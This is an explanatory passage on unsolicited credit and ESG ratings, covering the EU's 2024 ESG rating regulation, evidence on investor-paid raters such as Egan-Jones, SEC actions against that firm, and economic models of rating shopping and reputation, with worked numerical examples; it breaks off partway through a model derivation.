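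The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026, extends these ideas to ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. These ratings cover matters such as pollution, working conditions and how the board operates. Some ESG raters charge the companies they grade, but others sell their ratings to investors, as the bond-rating agencies did before 1970, so a rater may well grade a company it has never dealt with.

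The new rules resemble those for credit ratings, with some differences:

| | Credit ratings | ESG ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice to the rated party | One full working day | Two full working days |
| When the rater must give notice | Before every rating or outlook | Before the first rating only |
| What the rated party can see | The principal grounds for the rating | On request and free of charge, the data the rater holds about it, including estimates |
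| What the label on an unsolicited rating must cover | Participation, and access to accounts, management and internal documents | Participation, access to management and internal documents, and whether the rater had told the party it would be rated |
| Colour code | Yes | No |

Access to the data matters most to companies that have not cooperated, because raters often fill gaps with estimates. Suppose a rater assumes that a factory emits the industry average of 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, when the company has measured 30,000. The company can now find the mistake and report it. It cannot argue that emissions should count for less, because the EU describes the check as "a pure fact-checking tool" that must not influence the rater's methods or conclusion. To correct the estimate, the company may have to reveal figures it had preferred to keep private, so the rule also encourages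 participation.

If the company still objects once the rating is published, it can complain that the rater made factual errors, misapplied its method or represented the company unfairly. Staff who had no part in the rating must investigate and report back. No public authority can overrule the result, because the regulation forbids ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings.

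The regulation also limits what a rater can gain from grading a company uninvited. A rater may not sell consulting services, so it cannot publish a poor grade and then charge the company for advice on improving it, though it can still try to sell the company a rating. For each rating, the rater must record whether the company requested it, and it must keep accounts of the fees it receives from companies it rates. It must keep these records for at least five years, so ESMA could examine them if a company alleged that it had received a lower grade for refusing to pay.

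Many companies will not benefit from the advance notice. Raters need not warn a company about updates, so one that already had a rating before July 2026 may never receive a warning from that rater. For up to three years, small raters can use a lighter regime that requires them to label unsolicited ratings but not to give notice or run the complaints procedure. Larger raters already operating in the EU had until early November 2026 to apply for authorisation, and may continue to work while ESMA considers their applications. Non-profit organisations that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes are fully exempt, so a campaign group can still grade a company without warning it or labelling the result.

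## Raters paid by investors (1995–2026)

ESG raters that sell their grades to investors grade companies without waiting for a request, as do the few credit raters still funded by subscriptions. These credit raters cover companies whose bonds their subscribers own or might buy, whether or not the companies want a rating, so unsolicited ratings are their normal product.

A rater paid by investors has no rating fee to extract from issuers, so it lacks the motive that Hannover Re alleged. Rating a sound company as junk would only give the rater's subscribers bad advice. A company that dislikes its rating also can't drop the rater, because the company never hired it.

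Most of the evidence on investor-paid raters comes from one small firm, Egan-Jones. Sean Egan, the witness who raised the Hannover Re case in the Senate, co-founded it in 1995. The firm based its ratings on public information and sold them to institutional investors. The SEC registered it as an NRSRO in December 2007, nine years after it first sought recognition.

### What subscribers want from a grade

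Subscribers don't always want an accurate grade. A fund that owns a bond gains if an upgrade raises its price, while a fund that has sold the bond short (borrowed and sold it, hoping to buy it back for less) gains if a downgrade lowers the price. An active trader wants early warnings, even if some turn out to be wrong.

An insurer may want a high grade because regulators let insurers hold less capital against better-rated bonds. If an insurer buys a risky bond that pays 8 per cent and its regulator accepts a rater's A for the bond, the insurer earns the 8 per cent but has to hold only as much capital as it would for a safe bond. It therefore has much the same incentive as the issuer to favour inflated ratings.

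Egan-Jones had told the SEC that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions in particular securities. In 2013 the SEC found that this was false, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). Staff knew some clients' positions, and on at least three occasions somebody passed the information to Egan, who was also the main analyst. He could therefore have acted on it, though having the information does not prove that he did.

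Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, who wrote the blog post, tested whether such knowledge could change a rating. They asked graduate business students to act as rating analysts and gave them a credit model's output for two companies, one safer and one riskier. Some students learned that an important client owned the companies' securities, and others learned that the client had bet against them. The students gave higher ratings in the first case and lower ones in the second. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, presumably because the students expected those investors to notice it.

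Students in an experiment have no career or reputation to protect, so the size of the effect may be different at a real agency. The direction is plausible, though, and the result suggests that the danger is greatest for companies that few experts follow.

### Measuring an early warning

Investor-paid raters mainly claim to be faster than issuer-paid raters, and the simplest measure of speed is lead time, the number of days between a downgrade and a default. Suppose a company defaults on 1 December, after its investor-paid rater cut it to junk on 1 March and its issuer-paid rater did so on 1 October. The lead times are 275 and 61 days, so the investor-paid rater was 214 days faster.

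Lehman Brothers is an extreme real case. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness...*, recount that Moody's put the bank's A2 rating on watch on 10 September 2008. Moody's kept that rating until Lehman filed for bankruptcy five days later, then cut it the same day by ten notches to B3, a junk rating.

Lead time covers only the companies that defaulted, so a rater could score well by downgrading almost everybody. Egan-Jones advertises its early warnings on Enron, WorldCom and Lehman, but an investor would also need to know how many companies it downgraded that then survived. In an invented example, two raters cover the same 1,000 investment-grade bonds, of which 20 default within a year:

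| | Quick rater | Slow rater |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds cut to junk before any default | 100 | 30 |
| Defaults among those bonds | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms | 84 | 18 |
| Defaults without a warning | 4 | 8 |

Suppose an investor owns $1 million of each bond and must sell any that is downgraded to junk. Each forced sale costs $20,000, and each default without a warning costs $600,000. Following the quick rater costs $4.4 million, and following the slow one costs $5.4 million. If each forced sale costs $50,000 instead, following the quick rater costs more, at $7.4 million against $6.3 million.

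Many large institutions are in this position because their contracts require them to sell when a bond loses its investment grade. Mark Soliman, an accounting professor who studied Egan-Jones, told LaPlante (2005) that such investors could not handle the volatility of the firm's ratings. He added that a downgrade by Moody's could itself push a company into bankruptcy. Contracts and regulations did not yet refer to Egan-Jones's ratings, so it could change them with less harm to everyone.

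### Did Egan-Jones move first?

*An examination of rating agencies' actions around the investment-grade boundary* (Johnson 2003), a Federal Reserve paper published in a journal the next year, found that one-day downgrades from BBB-, the last grade above junk, tended to be larger than those from neighbouring grades. This might be because falling to junk badly damages some companies, or because S&P leaves companies at BBB- while their condition worsens and then has to lower their ratings by more.

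Johnson's comparison suggests that S&P was slow to change its grades. When S&P did change one, the new grade tended to match the one Egan-Jones had given at least ten weeks earlier, according to an extract in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a promotional page. Johnson inferred that S&P's large downgrades followed bad news that had built up steadily and that Egan-Jones had already taken into account. But the comparison starts from companies whose grade S&P changed, so it would not count false alarms in which Egan-Jones downgraded a company and S&P rightly never followed.

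William Beaver, Catherine Shakespeare and Soliman compared Egan-Jones with Moody's across the whole rating scale, using data up to 2002. Accounts of their study, published in 2006, differ on how the two agencies compared on bad news. LaPlante, writing for Stanford's business school while the work was in progress, reports that Egan-Jones was well ahead on good news and that its ratings followed share and bond prices more closely, but that Moody's was better at reflecting bad news and predicting default. Berwart and colleagues, summarising the published version, report that Egan-Jones led by up to six months on upgrades and by one to four months on downgrades.

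The two accounts are compatible on default, because a rater can change its ratings first and still be worse at predicting which companies will fail. They are harder to reconcile on bad news. Egan-Jones's own page has a more flattering figure, "up to 237 days ahead", but this is a maximum and doesn't show the usual lead.

To find out who was leading, Berwart and colleagues used a test devised by the economist Clive Granger, which asks whether one agency's past actions help to predict another's. For downgrades by S&P, the equation is roughly

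S&P downgrade this month = a + b × S&P's downgrades in the past six months + c × Egan-Jones's downgrades in the past six months + error,

with a separate b and c for each month. If the Egan-Jones terms improve the prediction, Egan-Jones leads S&P. They then swapped the two agencies, since each might lead the other at different times, and did the same with Moody's and Fitch. The data ran from July 1997 to December 2007.

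Earlier studies had found that Egan-Jones led the large agencies on downgrades, but not the reverse. When Berwart and colleagues added the years after June 2002, they found that each led the other. A downgrade by Egan-Jones made one by the large agencies more likely for up to six months, and a downgrade by the large agencies made one by Egan-Jones more likely for up to four months. Egan-Jones still led on upgrades. Berwart and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from Congress and the SEC on the large agencies after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, which fits the timing.

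Share prices suggest that investors still learned more from Egan-Jones. When no other agency had acted in the previous month, prices fell after a downgrade by any agency, but fell most after one by Egan-Jones. Its downgrades moved prices even when they followed another agency's. However, predicting another agency's grade is weaker evidence than predicting default. As Soliman recognised, a rater that simply downgraded companies when their share prices fell would also be ahead of S&P much of the time.

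### Payment or official status?

Before December 2007, Egan-Jones differed from Moody's in that investors paid it and it was not an NRSRO, so regulations did not refer to its ratings. Either difference could explain why it changed its ratings sooner. *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2016) tests the two explanations by comparing its ratings before and after it registered as an NRSRO that month. If its lack of a regulatory role had made it faster, registration should have made it more like Moody's. It stayed faster and continued to treat good and bad news more evenly, so payment by investors is the better explanation.

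Some evidence also comes from a second investor-paid rater, Rapid Ratings, which Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared with Moody's. Lee and colleagues (2021) count this study among those that found the investor-paid model superior.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, disagree. They compared Egan-Jones's corporate ratings with those of all three large agencies and found that neither investor payment nor issuer payment produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer multi-notch downgrades, but it was more likely to reverse itself. Investors reacted more strongly to the issuer-paid agencies' changes, the opposite of what Berwart and colleagues found for the years up to 2007.

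Fitch and S&P both charge issuers, but one was stricter than Egan-Jones and the other more lenient, so it is hard to treat Egan-Jones and S&P as representative of two business models. There is strong evidence that Egan-Jones acts sooner, but weaker evidence that its grades are more accurate. Egan-Jones worked from public documents but wasn't consistently harsher than agencies that had seen private ones, so a lack of information doesn't always produce a low grade.

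### How S&P reacted

An uninvited rater might also do good by making other raters more careful. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, using about 12,000 observations of 588 companies from 1999 to 2011.

Xia estimated each company's chance of default from its debts and share price, much as distance-to-default studies do, and checked how closely S&P's grades followed it. The link was weak before Egan-Jones arrived, but afterwards S&P's grades became about three times as responsive to credit risk, according to CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014). Share prices also fell further in the three days around an S&P downgrade, a sign that its downgrades had become more informative.

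S&P seemed to react only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation. If a company defaults after S&P has rated it BBB and a competitor has rated it BB, investors will ask why S&P missed the problem. Earlier research had found that issuer-paid agencies became more lenient when Fitch grew as a competitor, since an issuer could take its fee to whichever agency rated it highest. Issuers don't have this leverage over a rater paid by investors.

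However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. Subscribers may have asked about a company because it was in trouble, and S&P's analysts may have been about to look harder at it for the same reason. Egan-Jones would then start with a lower grade and S&P would later move towards it, even if Egan-Jones had no influence on S&P. The study period also includes the reforms that followed Enron, which pushed S&P to be more careful with all its ratings. Xia used three additional approaches to test for cause and effect. Companies also entered the sample at different times, which helps separate the effect of Egan-Jones's coverage from that of the reforms, but only random coverage would fully solve the problem of Egan-Jones choosing which companies to cover.

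Some other findings make a real effect more likely:

- Managers disclosed more bad news voluntarily once Egan-Jones covered their company, according to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*. The effect was larger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their grades, and S&P's coverage had no such effect.
- Lenders demanded more interest when S&P's grade was more favourable than Egan-Jones's, as Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*. Some companies with generous S&P grades borrowed from better-informed lenders instead of selling bonds.
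- In China, an agency that combines investor payment with a public mission began work in 2010. Issuer-paid agencies became readier to downgrade the companies it also covered, whether or not those companies had asked it for a rating.

The Chinese case is useful because it does not depend on Egan-Jones. Some evidence points against the bond-yield result. In a 2012 paper that Egan-Jones quotes, Xia and Günter Strobl found that S&P's grades exceeded Egan-Jones's most often where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. They found no sign that investors charged more interest in those cases, and suggested that investors might not have noticed. Badoer and colleagues used a different test, based on the gap between the two grades, which an investor could see by subscribing to Egan-Jones.

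### Secret enough to sell, public enough to matter

Subscribers pay for a grade because they can trade on it before others do. Bhattacharya, Wei and Xia (2019), in *Follow the money*, examined institutions' share trades and found a group of small institutions that consistently followed an investor-paid rater. These institutions often reacted more strongly to its grades than to earnings announcements or analysts' recommendations. They outperformed institutions that did not follow the rater, and their own results improved after they started following it. That improvement suggests the outperformance was not just a result of skilled investors being more inclined to subscribe, though the institutions may also have hired better staff at the same time.

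The grades can leak to investors who haven't paid for them, as the old manuals did when people photocopied them, and a subscriber's trades may reveal the grades even if the subscriber tells nobody. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, includes this free riding among the reasons that investor-paid ratings fail to take over the market in a theoretical model.

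Leaks reduce the rater's income, but they probably help its grades discipline other raters. A grade can embarrass S&P only if S&P's own investors might hear about it. If Egan-Jones kept all its ratings secret, it could sell each one for more, but S&P would have less reason to care about them.

### The SEC's case against Egan-Jones

In December 2008, a year after its first registration, Egan-Jones also registered to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans. The SEC later accused it of wilful and material misstatements in registering for these two classes. The firm and Egan settled in January 2013, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Temporarily Bars Major NRSRO from Rating ABS issuers* (2013). Risk.net's *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC* noted that it was the first agency to lose NRSRO status. It lost that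 status only for the two classes and kept its registration for companies, insurers and financial institutions.

The SEC had revoked the two registrations outright and allowed Egan-Jones to reapply after 18 months, although news reports called this an 18-month ban. The firm still had not regained them 13 years later. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists two further orders against the firm in 2018 and another against the firm and Egan in 2022.

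Egan-Jones applied to regain both classes in October 2025 and completed the application in January 2026. An applicant needs at least two large institutions per class to certify that they have used its ratings for the past three years. On 23 March the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) questioned whether the certificates were valid, what period they covered, and when Egan-Jones had begun to issue ratings in these classes. Citing earlier inspections, the SEC also doubted that the firm had enough money and management "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) reported that Egan defended the firm's resources in a letter.

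The SEC heard the case through sealed written submissions and refused the application on 12 August 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) replied the next day that it expected to be able to address any concerns and that its other registrations were unaffected. Because the submissions are sealed, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the SEC was right about the firm's resources. The SEC's doubts are a reason for caution about Egan-Jones as a rater of complex securities, but they do not invalidate the studies of the firm's timeliness, which cover corporate ratings, mostly from earlier years.

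### Who pays Egan-Jones now

In the same week as the March order, the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption from a limit on revenue from a single client. The limit bars a registered agency from rating a client that supplies 10 per cent or more of its annual net revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). The firm said the dispute arose from a client's request in November 2025 for an unusually large number of ratings.

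The limit restricts small agencies most. An agency with revenue of $30 million reaches it when one client pays $3 million, while an agency with revenue of $3 billion can take almost $300 million from a client. In 2008 the SEC gave temporary exemptions to two small raters, LACE Financial and Realpoint. But a rater that depends on one client for a large part of its income has an obvious reason to please that client, whether the client is an issuer or an investor.

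The request also shows how far the firm has moved from only selling subscriptions. Egan-Jones now rates private placements, which are securities that a borrower sells directly to a few institutions. This is part of its business in private credit, where funds and insurers lend to companies outside the public bond market. Private borrowers often publish no accounts, so a rater can seldom grade them from public documents, and somebody usually has to order the rating and supply the information.

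That customer may be the borrower, or an insurer that has made the loan and needs a rating for its capital requirement. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, recognises Egan-Jones as a rating provider. If only the lender ordered a rating, S&P's definition would class it as unsolicited because the issuer had not asked for it, even though a customer who wanted a particular result was paying for it.

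Neither Egan-Jones's August statement nor the SEC's March order gives the share of the firm's income that comes from subscriptions, from lenders who order ratings, or from issuers. Some clients clearly pay Egan-Jones for ratings they request, so it no longer has only subscribers to satisfy. Findings about its ratings from 1997 to 2011 may not apply to the ratings it now produces on request.

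## Rating shopping and how an uninvited rating limits it (2008–2015)

Issuers could not withhold Egan-Jones's early ratings, but they can shop among the raters they hire. After highly rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, economists worked out how much harm rating shopping could do, and some asked whether uninvited ratings would reduce that harm.

### The best of two honest grades

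Suppose two raters grade the same bond. Each grade equals the bond's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each rater is right on average. The issuer gets both grades and publishes only the higher one.

The difference between the grades has a standard deviation of √2, so the average gap between them is 2/√π, or about 1.13. The higher grade is half of that gap above the midpoint, and the midpoint is right on average. The published grade is therefore too high by 1/√π on average, or about 0.56. With three raters the bias is about 0.85, and with four it is just over 1. Adding honest raters increases the inflation as long as the issuer publishes only the best grade.

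Suppose the rater whose grade the issuer suppressed publishes it anyway with probability p, and readers average the two grades. The bias is zero when both grades are visible and 0.56 when only one is, so on average it is (1−p) × 0.56. If p is a quarter, the bias falls only to 0.42. This formula assumes that issuers keep shopping as before, although the risk of exposure might stop some of them.

### Why complex securities invite shopping

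In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp use rating shopping to explain why rating inflation appeared when it did. They attribute the timing to the growing complexity of the assets. Payment alone could not explain a recent change, because issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

Their raters all make unbiased forecasts. If an asset is simple, the forecasts are nearly the same and the issuer gains little by choosing among them. In the example above, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so errors a tenth as large would produce a bias of only 0.06. On a real scale, two raters who differ by a tenth of a notch will usually publish the same rating. Honest raters can disagree much more about a complex asset, such as a security backed by thousands of mortgages, because its value depends on how many borrowers default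 at the same time.

Investors in the model do not account for the issuer choosing which rating to publish, so they treat the published grade as an unbiased forecast and pay too much. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition among raters would worsen the problem. Ratings initiated by investors would reduce the bias but could destroy the market for information.

The assumption about investors is the weak point, because a fund manager who knows that issuers publish the better of two grades can subtract 0.56. Kronlund's *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) suggests that buyers of corporate bonds do something like this. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favour the company, especially if the bond had only one rating. Bonds with these generous ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, but investors had demanded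 higher yields on them from the start.

### Investors who expect shopping

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, show why rating shopping can be harmful even if investors adjust for it. (Chester Spatt is the former SEC chief economist who had asked in 2005 why agencies would give away ratings.) In their model, everyone is rational, and an issuer that knows no more about its project than investors do can buy ratings from two honest raters, one after the other. The result depends on whether investors can see which raters the issuer has approached.

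Rating shopping fails if investors can tell how many grades an issuer has bought. When an issuer has bought two grades and published one, investors assume that the other is low, since the issuer would have published a high one. The issuer then gains nothing by hiding a grade, and buys a second one only if the information is worth its cost.

If investors can't see the contacts, they can't tell whether a missing grade was low or never existed. With the values behind one of Sangiorgi and Spatt's illustrations, a project that costs $100 has a 40 per cent chance of being good. A good project returns $200 and a bad one returns nothing. Each rater is right 90 per cent of the time. A project with one high grade is worth $171, and one with two high grades is worth $196. One high and one low grade cancel out, so the project is worth $80, less than it costs.

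An issuer whose first grade is high is tempted to buy a second. The second grade has a 79 per cent chance of also being high, which would raise the price by $25. If it is low, the issuer can hide it and still sell for $171. The second grade is worth about $20 to the issuer but only about $4 to society, which benefits only when the grade stops a bad project. If the grade costs $18 to produce, the issuer has an incentive to buy it even though it costs more than it is worth to society.

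Investors know that an issuer may hide a low grade, so they pay less for a project with a single high grade. In the equilibrium that Sangiorgi and Spatt illustrate, an issuer with a high first grade buys a second grade 68 per cent of the time. When investors see only one high grade, they estimate a chance of about 31 per cent that the issuer is hiding a low one, and they pay $143 for the project.

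| What investors see | Chance that the project fails |
|---|---|
| One high grade, when nobody shops | 14% |
| One high grade, when the issuer may have shopped | 29% |
| Two high grades | 2% |

The $143 price matches the projects' average value, but no single project is worth that amount. An issuer that bought only one grade sells a $171 project for $143, while one that is hiding a low grade sells an $80 project for the same price. The second issuer has also spent $100 on a project worth $80, and no discount on the price recovers that loss. In an online appendix, Sangiorgi and Spatt reach similar conclusions with normally distributed errors like those in the first example.

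Raters gain from keeping their contacts with issuers secret, and Sangiorgi and Spatt find that they would choose to do so if they could. In this equilibrium, the second rater can charge about $42 for a grade that costs it $18, whereas it would sell nothing if contacts were visible.

One proposed remedy for rating shopping is to make issuers disclose every preliminary rating they receive. The SEC proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it. A 2008 settlement between New York's attorney general and the three large agencies instead required fees for preliminary ratings, which makes shopping more expensive but does not reveal it. The number of ratings an issuer published is a poor substitute for disclosure. Kronlund found that issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond, so a bond may end up with several ratings even though its first buyers saw only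 the best one.

An uninvited rating can partly substitute for disclosure. Suppose, in the same example, that when an issuer hides a low grade, the rater publishes it anyway with probability p. The shopper then risks losing the $71 profit it would have made by stopping at one high grade. If investors pay $171 for a lone high grade and the second grade costs the issuer $18, shopping stops being worthwhile once p exceeds about 10 per cent. Under the averaging formula, a risk that small would remove only a tenth of the bias. Deterrence is much stronger here because the second grade was barely worth buying at $18. If it cost $10, p would need to exceed 63 per cent.

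A rater that sells second grades has little reason to expose the customers who buy them, however. It needs some other motive to publish.

### Wang and Xu: competition when every grade appears

In *Race to the Top*, Wang and Xu (2015) drop the assumption that raters are honest. One issuer asks several raters for preliminary grades. Each receives a small information fee, and the rater with the highest grade also receives a publication fee. A rater may report a higher grade than it believes is right, but once its grade is public, it suffers a reputational loss equal to the gap between the grade and the asset's actual return. Investors know that the issuer picks the highest grade, but not how many raters competed or what they were paid.

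When only the winning rating is published, a losing rater faces no penalty for exaggerating. A single rater reports honestly because it will get the publication fee anyway. With more raters, each has to offer a higher rating than the others to win the fee, and inflation rises towards the fee's full value.

Wang and Xu then let the losers publish too. Exaggeration now costs a rater its reputation whether or not it wins, while its chance of winning shrinks as competitors enter. In an invented example, the publication fee is $100,000, and a grade high enough to compete for it costs $40,000 in reputation if it appears. All the raters have an equal chance of winning, and an honest grade would never win. The expected gain from exaggerating, leaving aside the information fee, is:

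| | Two raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winning grade appears | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Every grade appears | $10,000 | −$20,000 |

Competition therefore reduces rating inflation when every grade is published, but increases it when the issuer controls publication. Investors also benefit from seeing several grades instead of one. Some inflation remains because a rater can still win the fee by giving a high grade. Inflation disappears only if a third party pays every rater the same amount regardless of its grade.

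The direction of Wang and Xu's result is convincing, but their formula is fragile because it leaves out the asset's average return. It sets an inflated grade equal to the publication fee multiplied by the rater's chance of having the most favourable information. If every asset returned ten points more, honest grades would rise by ten and the formula could stop producing any inflation, even though the raters' incentives would be the same. The comparison of a certain cost with an uncertain fee supports the conclusion better than the algebra does.

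### Ahmed: an uninvited grade that protects the rater's fees

Javed Ahmed, an economist at the Federal Reserve, reached a less favourable view of unsolicited ratings in *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (2014). His model has a single rater, so companies cannot shop for ratings. Companies know their own chances of success. Bond investors see only the rating, while banks can discover a company's quality but charge more for their loans. The rater chooses its fee and how much its ratings reveal.

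If bank loans are expensive, the rater reveals only that a company has paid. This still tells investors something, because a company with poor prospects would rather put its money somewhere safe than spend it on a rating. If bank loans become cheaper, the best companies threaten to leave the bond market, and the rater has to make its ratings more informative to keep those companies.

There is a limit to how much the rater can charge. Suppose 100 companies have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and investors will lend to an unrated company if unrated companies average at least 35 per cent. If only companies above 60 per cent will pay the fee, the unrated companies average 30 per cent and can't borrow. If the fee is higher and only companies above 80 per cent will pay it, the unrated companies average 40 per cent. Companies can then borrow without a rating, so the rater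 loses its customers.

Uninvited ratings let the rater charge the higher fee anyway. Suppose the rater publishes accurate grades for half of the companies with chances between 40 and 80 per cent. Those 20 companies can borrow, but the average chance among the 60 companies still without a grade falls to about 33 per cent, so investors refuse them. The 60 include 20 companies with chances above 40 per cent, some of which have projects worth funding. Ahmed therefore finds that unsolicited ratings must be informative to work, but they raise fees and leave some good projects without money.

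Ahmed also argues that it is more efficient for issuers to pay for ratings than for investors to, because an investor's payment would not reveal what the company knows about itself. This argument assumes that companies know more than investors do. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model they don't, so paying for a rating reveals nothing. In practice, a company's managers probably know more about its prospects than bondholders do, but the arranger of a mortgage security may not know much more about the loans than a rater does. Ahmed's argument is therefore stronger for corporate bonds than for the complex securities in which rating shopping did the most harm.

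Ahmed tested the model by examining whether a rating affected bond yields more after banks became stronger competitors, and found that it did. After the junk-bond market shut down temporarily in 1989, an unexpected rating point moved the yields of junk-rated issuers by an extra 0.20 to 0.24 percentage points, with no significant change for investment-grade issuers. This supports the claim about banks but does not test the claim about unsolicited ratings.

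### Can an outsider do the job?

Wang and Xu's "unsolicited" raters are those the issuer invited but did not choose. The issuer has shown them the deal and paid them an information fee that covers much of the cost of their work. A rater that the issuer never approached gets no such fee. It could charge investors, but they can free ride, and *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) adds that a rater selling information to investors earns more if market prices do not already reflect it, so it has an interest in keeping prices uninformative. The rater might also get money from issuers, if the prospect of a bad uninvited rating makes them more willing to pay for a solicited one.

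Public funding avoids these difficulties. Wang and Xu cite the Risk Management Institute at the National University of Singapore, which has provided free ratings of 25,000 companies in 14 economies. This shows that free ratings are feasible for companies that publish accounts. It is weaker evidence for private securities, where the main expense may be getting the data.

An outsider with poor information can make investors' estimates less accurate. In the earlier example of an issuer that publishes the better of two grades, averaging the published grade with an independent outsider's halves the bias, from 0.56 to 0.28, however large the outsider's errors are. But the average also includes those errors. If their standard deviation is more than about 1.7 times that of the hired raters' errors, the average has a larger mean squared error than the inflated grade alone. Investors who know how unreliable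 the outsider is can give its grade less weight and still gain some accuracy. Poor information was a serious obstacle for outsiders in structured finance, because arrangers showed the details of a deal only to the raters they had hired, until the SEC required them to give others access.

An agency that rates without being invited may also be biased. Earlier studies suggested that S&P graded some banks too harshly when the banks had not asked for a rating. Sangiorgi and Spatt observe that regulators once discouraged unsolicited ratings as a form of extortion but later valued them as a benchmark. They compare this to the economic theory of the "second best", in which one imperfection can offset another. If the two grades are averaged, one that is 0.56 too low cancels one that is 0.56 too high. But this works only for issuers that have shopped. If an issuer obtained a single accurate grade and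 published it, the average would be 0.28 too low.

Finally, an uninvited grade limits rating shopping only if investors read it. If the suppressed grade appears half the time and half of the readers notice it, the average bias across readers falls only from 0.56 to 0.42. The investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model ignore the issuer's choice of raters, so they need a second opinion most but seem the least likely to look for one. The corporate bond buyers in Kronlund's study were already demanding higher yields for inflated ratings, so an uninvited grade is useful to them mainly for identifying which bonds with a single good rating deserve it.

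## A model of the unsolicited rating as a threat (2010–2014)

An agency that charges issuers seems to undercut its own business when it rates some of them for free. Spatt (2005), in *Regulatory Issues and Economic Principles*, called this a puzzle. Spatt said the most natural explanation for an economist is that free ratings are lower, and that agencies use them to "punish" companies that would otherwise not pay.

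A few months earlier, Spatt (2004), in *Frictions in the Bond Market*, had asked what stopped agencies from using unsolicited ratings to "shake down" companies. Spatt also considered a kinder explanation, that an agency without private information cannot tell strong companies from weak ones and rates them alike. That might explain why unsolicited ratings are low, but not why agencies publish them or why a company that expects fair treatment would not hand over the information.

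In both speeches Spatt added that a punishment can influence companies even if agencies seldom carry it out. Paolo Fulghieri, Günter Strobl and Han Xia built a formal model of this idea, which they presented at conferences from 2010 and published in the Review of Financial Studies in 2014. They used it to test whether an agency that cares about its reputation would give a low unsolicited rating to a sound company that refused to pay.

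### Firms, investors and two types of agency

In Fulghieri and colleagues' model, firms have no money of their own and need investors to fund their projects. A good project may succeed, but a bad one always fails. Firms know which kind they have, but investors don't.

The model has one rating agency, and investors do not know whether it is honest or opportunistic. An honest agency reports what it knows, whether or not anyone pays. An opportunistic agency reports whatever earns it the most over two periods. The agency's reputation is the probability investors assign to its being honest.

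The worked example in this section uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The agency's reputation at the start | 0.5 |
| α | Share of projects that are good | 0.6 |
| q | Chance that a good project succeeds | 0.8 |
| I | Cost of a project | $1 million |
| R | Return on a successful project | $2.5 million |
| p | Chance that an opportunistic agency offers a high grade to a firm it knows is bad | 0.5 |
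| γ | Agency's share of the value that a high grade adds | 0.5 |

A good project is worth $2 million on average (0.8 × $2.5 million), and a bad one is worth nothing. Each period runs as follows:

1. A firm with a project decides whether to request a rating. If it does, the agency learns whether the project is good. If it doesn't, the agency still finds out with probability δ, and otherwise assumes that the firm has no project.
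2. The agency privately offers the firm a high or a low grade and names a fee.
3. The firm pays, and the agency publishes the grade as a solicited rating, or the firm refuses.
4. If the firm refuses, the agency can publish an unsolicited grade, which need not match the one it offered, or publish nothing.
5. Investors decide whether to fund the project, and everyone sees whether it succeeds.

The probability δ represents what an agency can learn from public documents. If δ is 0.3, a firm that doesn't ask for a rating has a 70 per cent chance of escaping notice. A good firm doesn't want to escape notice, so it always asks. A bad firm may prefer not to ask, because investors might mistake it for a firm that has no project yet but could have a good one next period.

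### How each grade changes the agency's reputation

Investors never see the agency's private offers. They judge it by the grades it publishes and by what happens to the firms, and they update their opinion using Bayes' rule. After a high grade, the agency's reputation becomes

μ(high) = μα ÷ [μα + (1 − μ)(α + (1 − α)p)].

Suppose 100 firms with projects all request ratings. An honest agency gives a high grade to the 60 good ones, while an opportunistic agency gives one to the same 60 and to half of the 40 bad ones, or 80 in all. If investors initially think the two types of agency are equally likely, a high grade lowers the probability that the agency is honest from 0.5 to 60 ÷ (60 + 80), or 0.43. A high grade therefore lowers the agency's reputation somewhat before anyone knows how the project turns out.

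Investors then estimate the chance that the firm is good, allowing for both types of agency:

chance good = μ(high) + [1 − μ(high)] × α ÷ [α + (1 − α)p].

This comes to 0.86. The market value of a highly rated firm is that chance multiplied by the average value of a good project:

V(high) = chance good × qR.

In the example it is $1.71 million. If investors fully trusted the agency, the same grade would make the firm worth $2 million, so a better reputation lets the agency charge more.

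The outcome of the project gives investors more evidence. If it succeeds, the firm must have been good, and both types of agency give high grades to every good firm. Success therefore restores the reputation to where it started:

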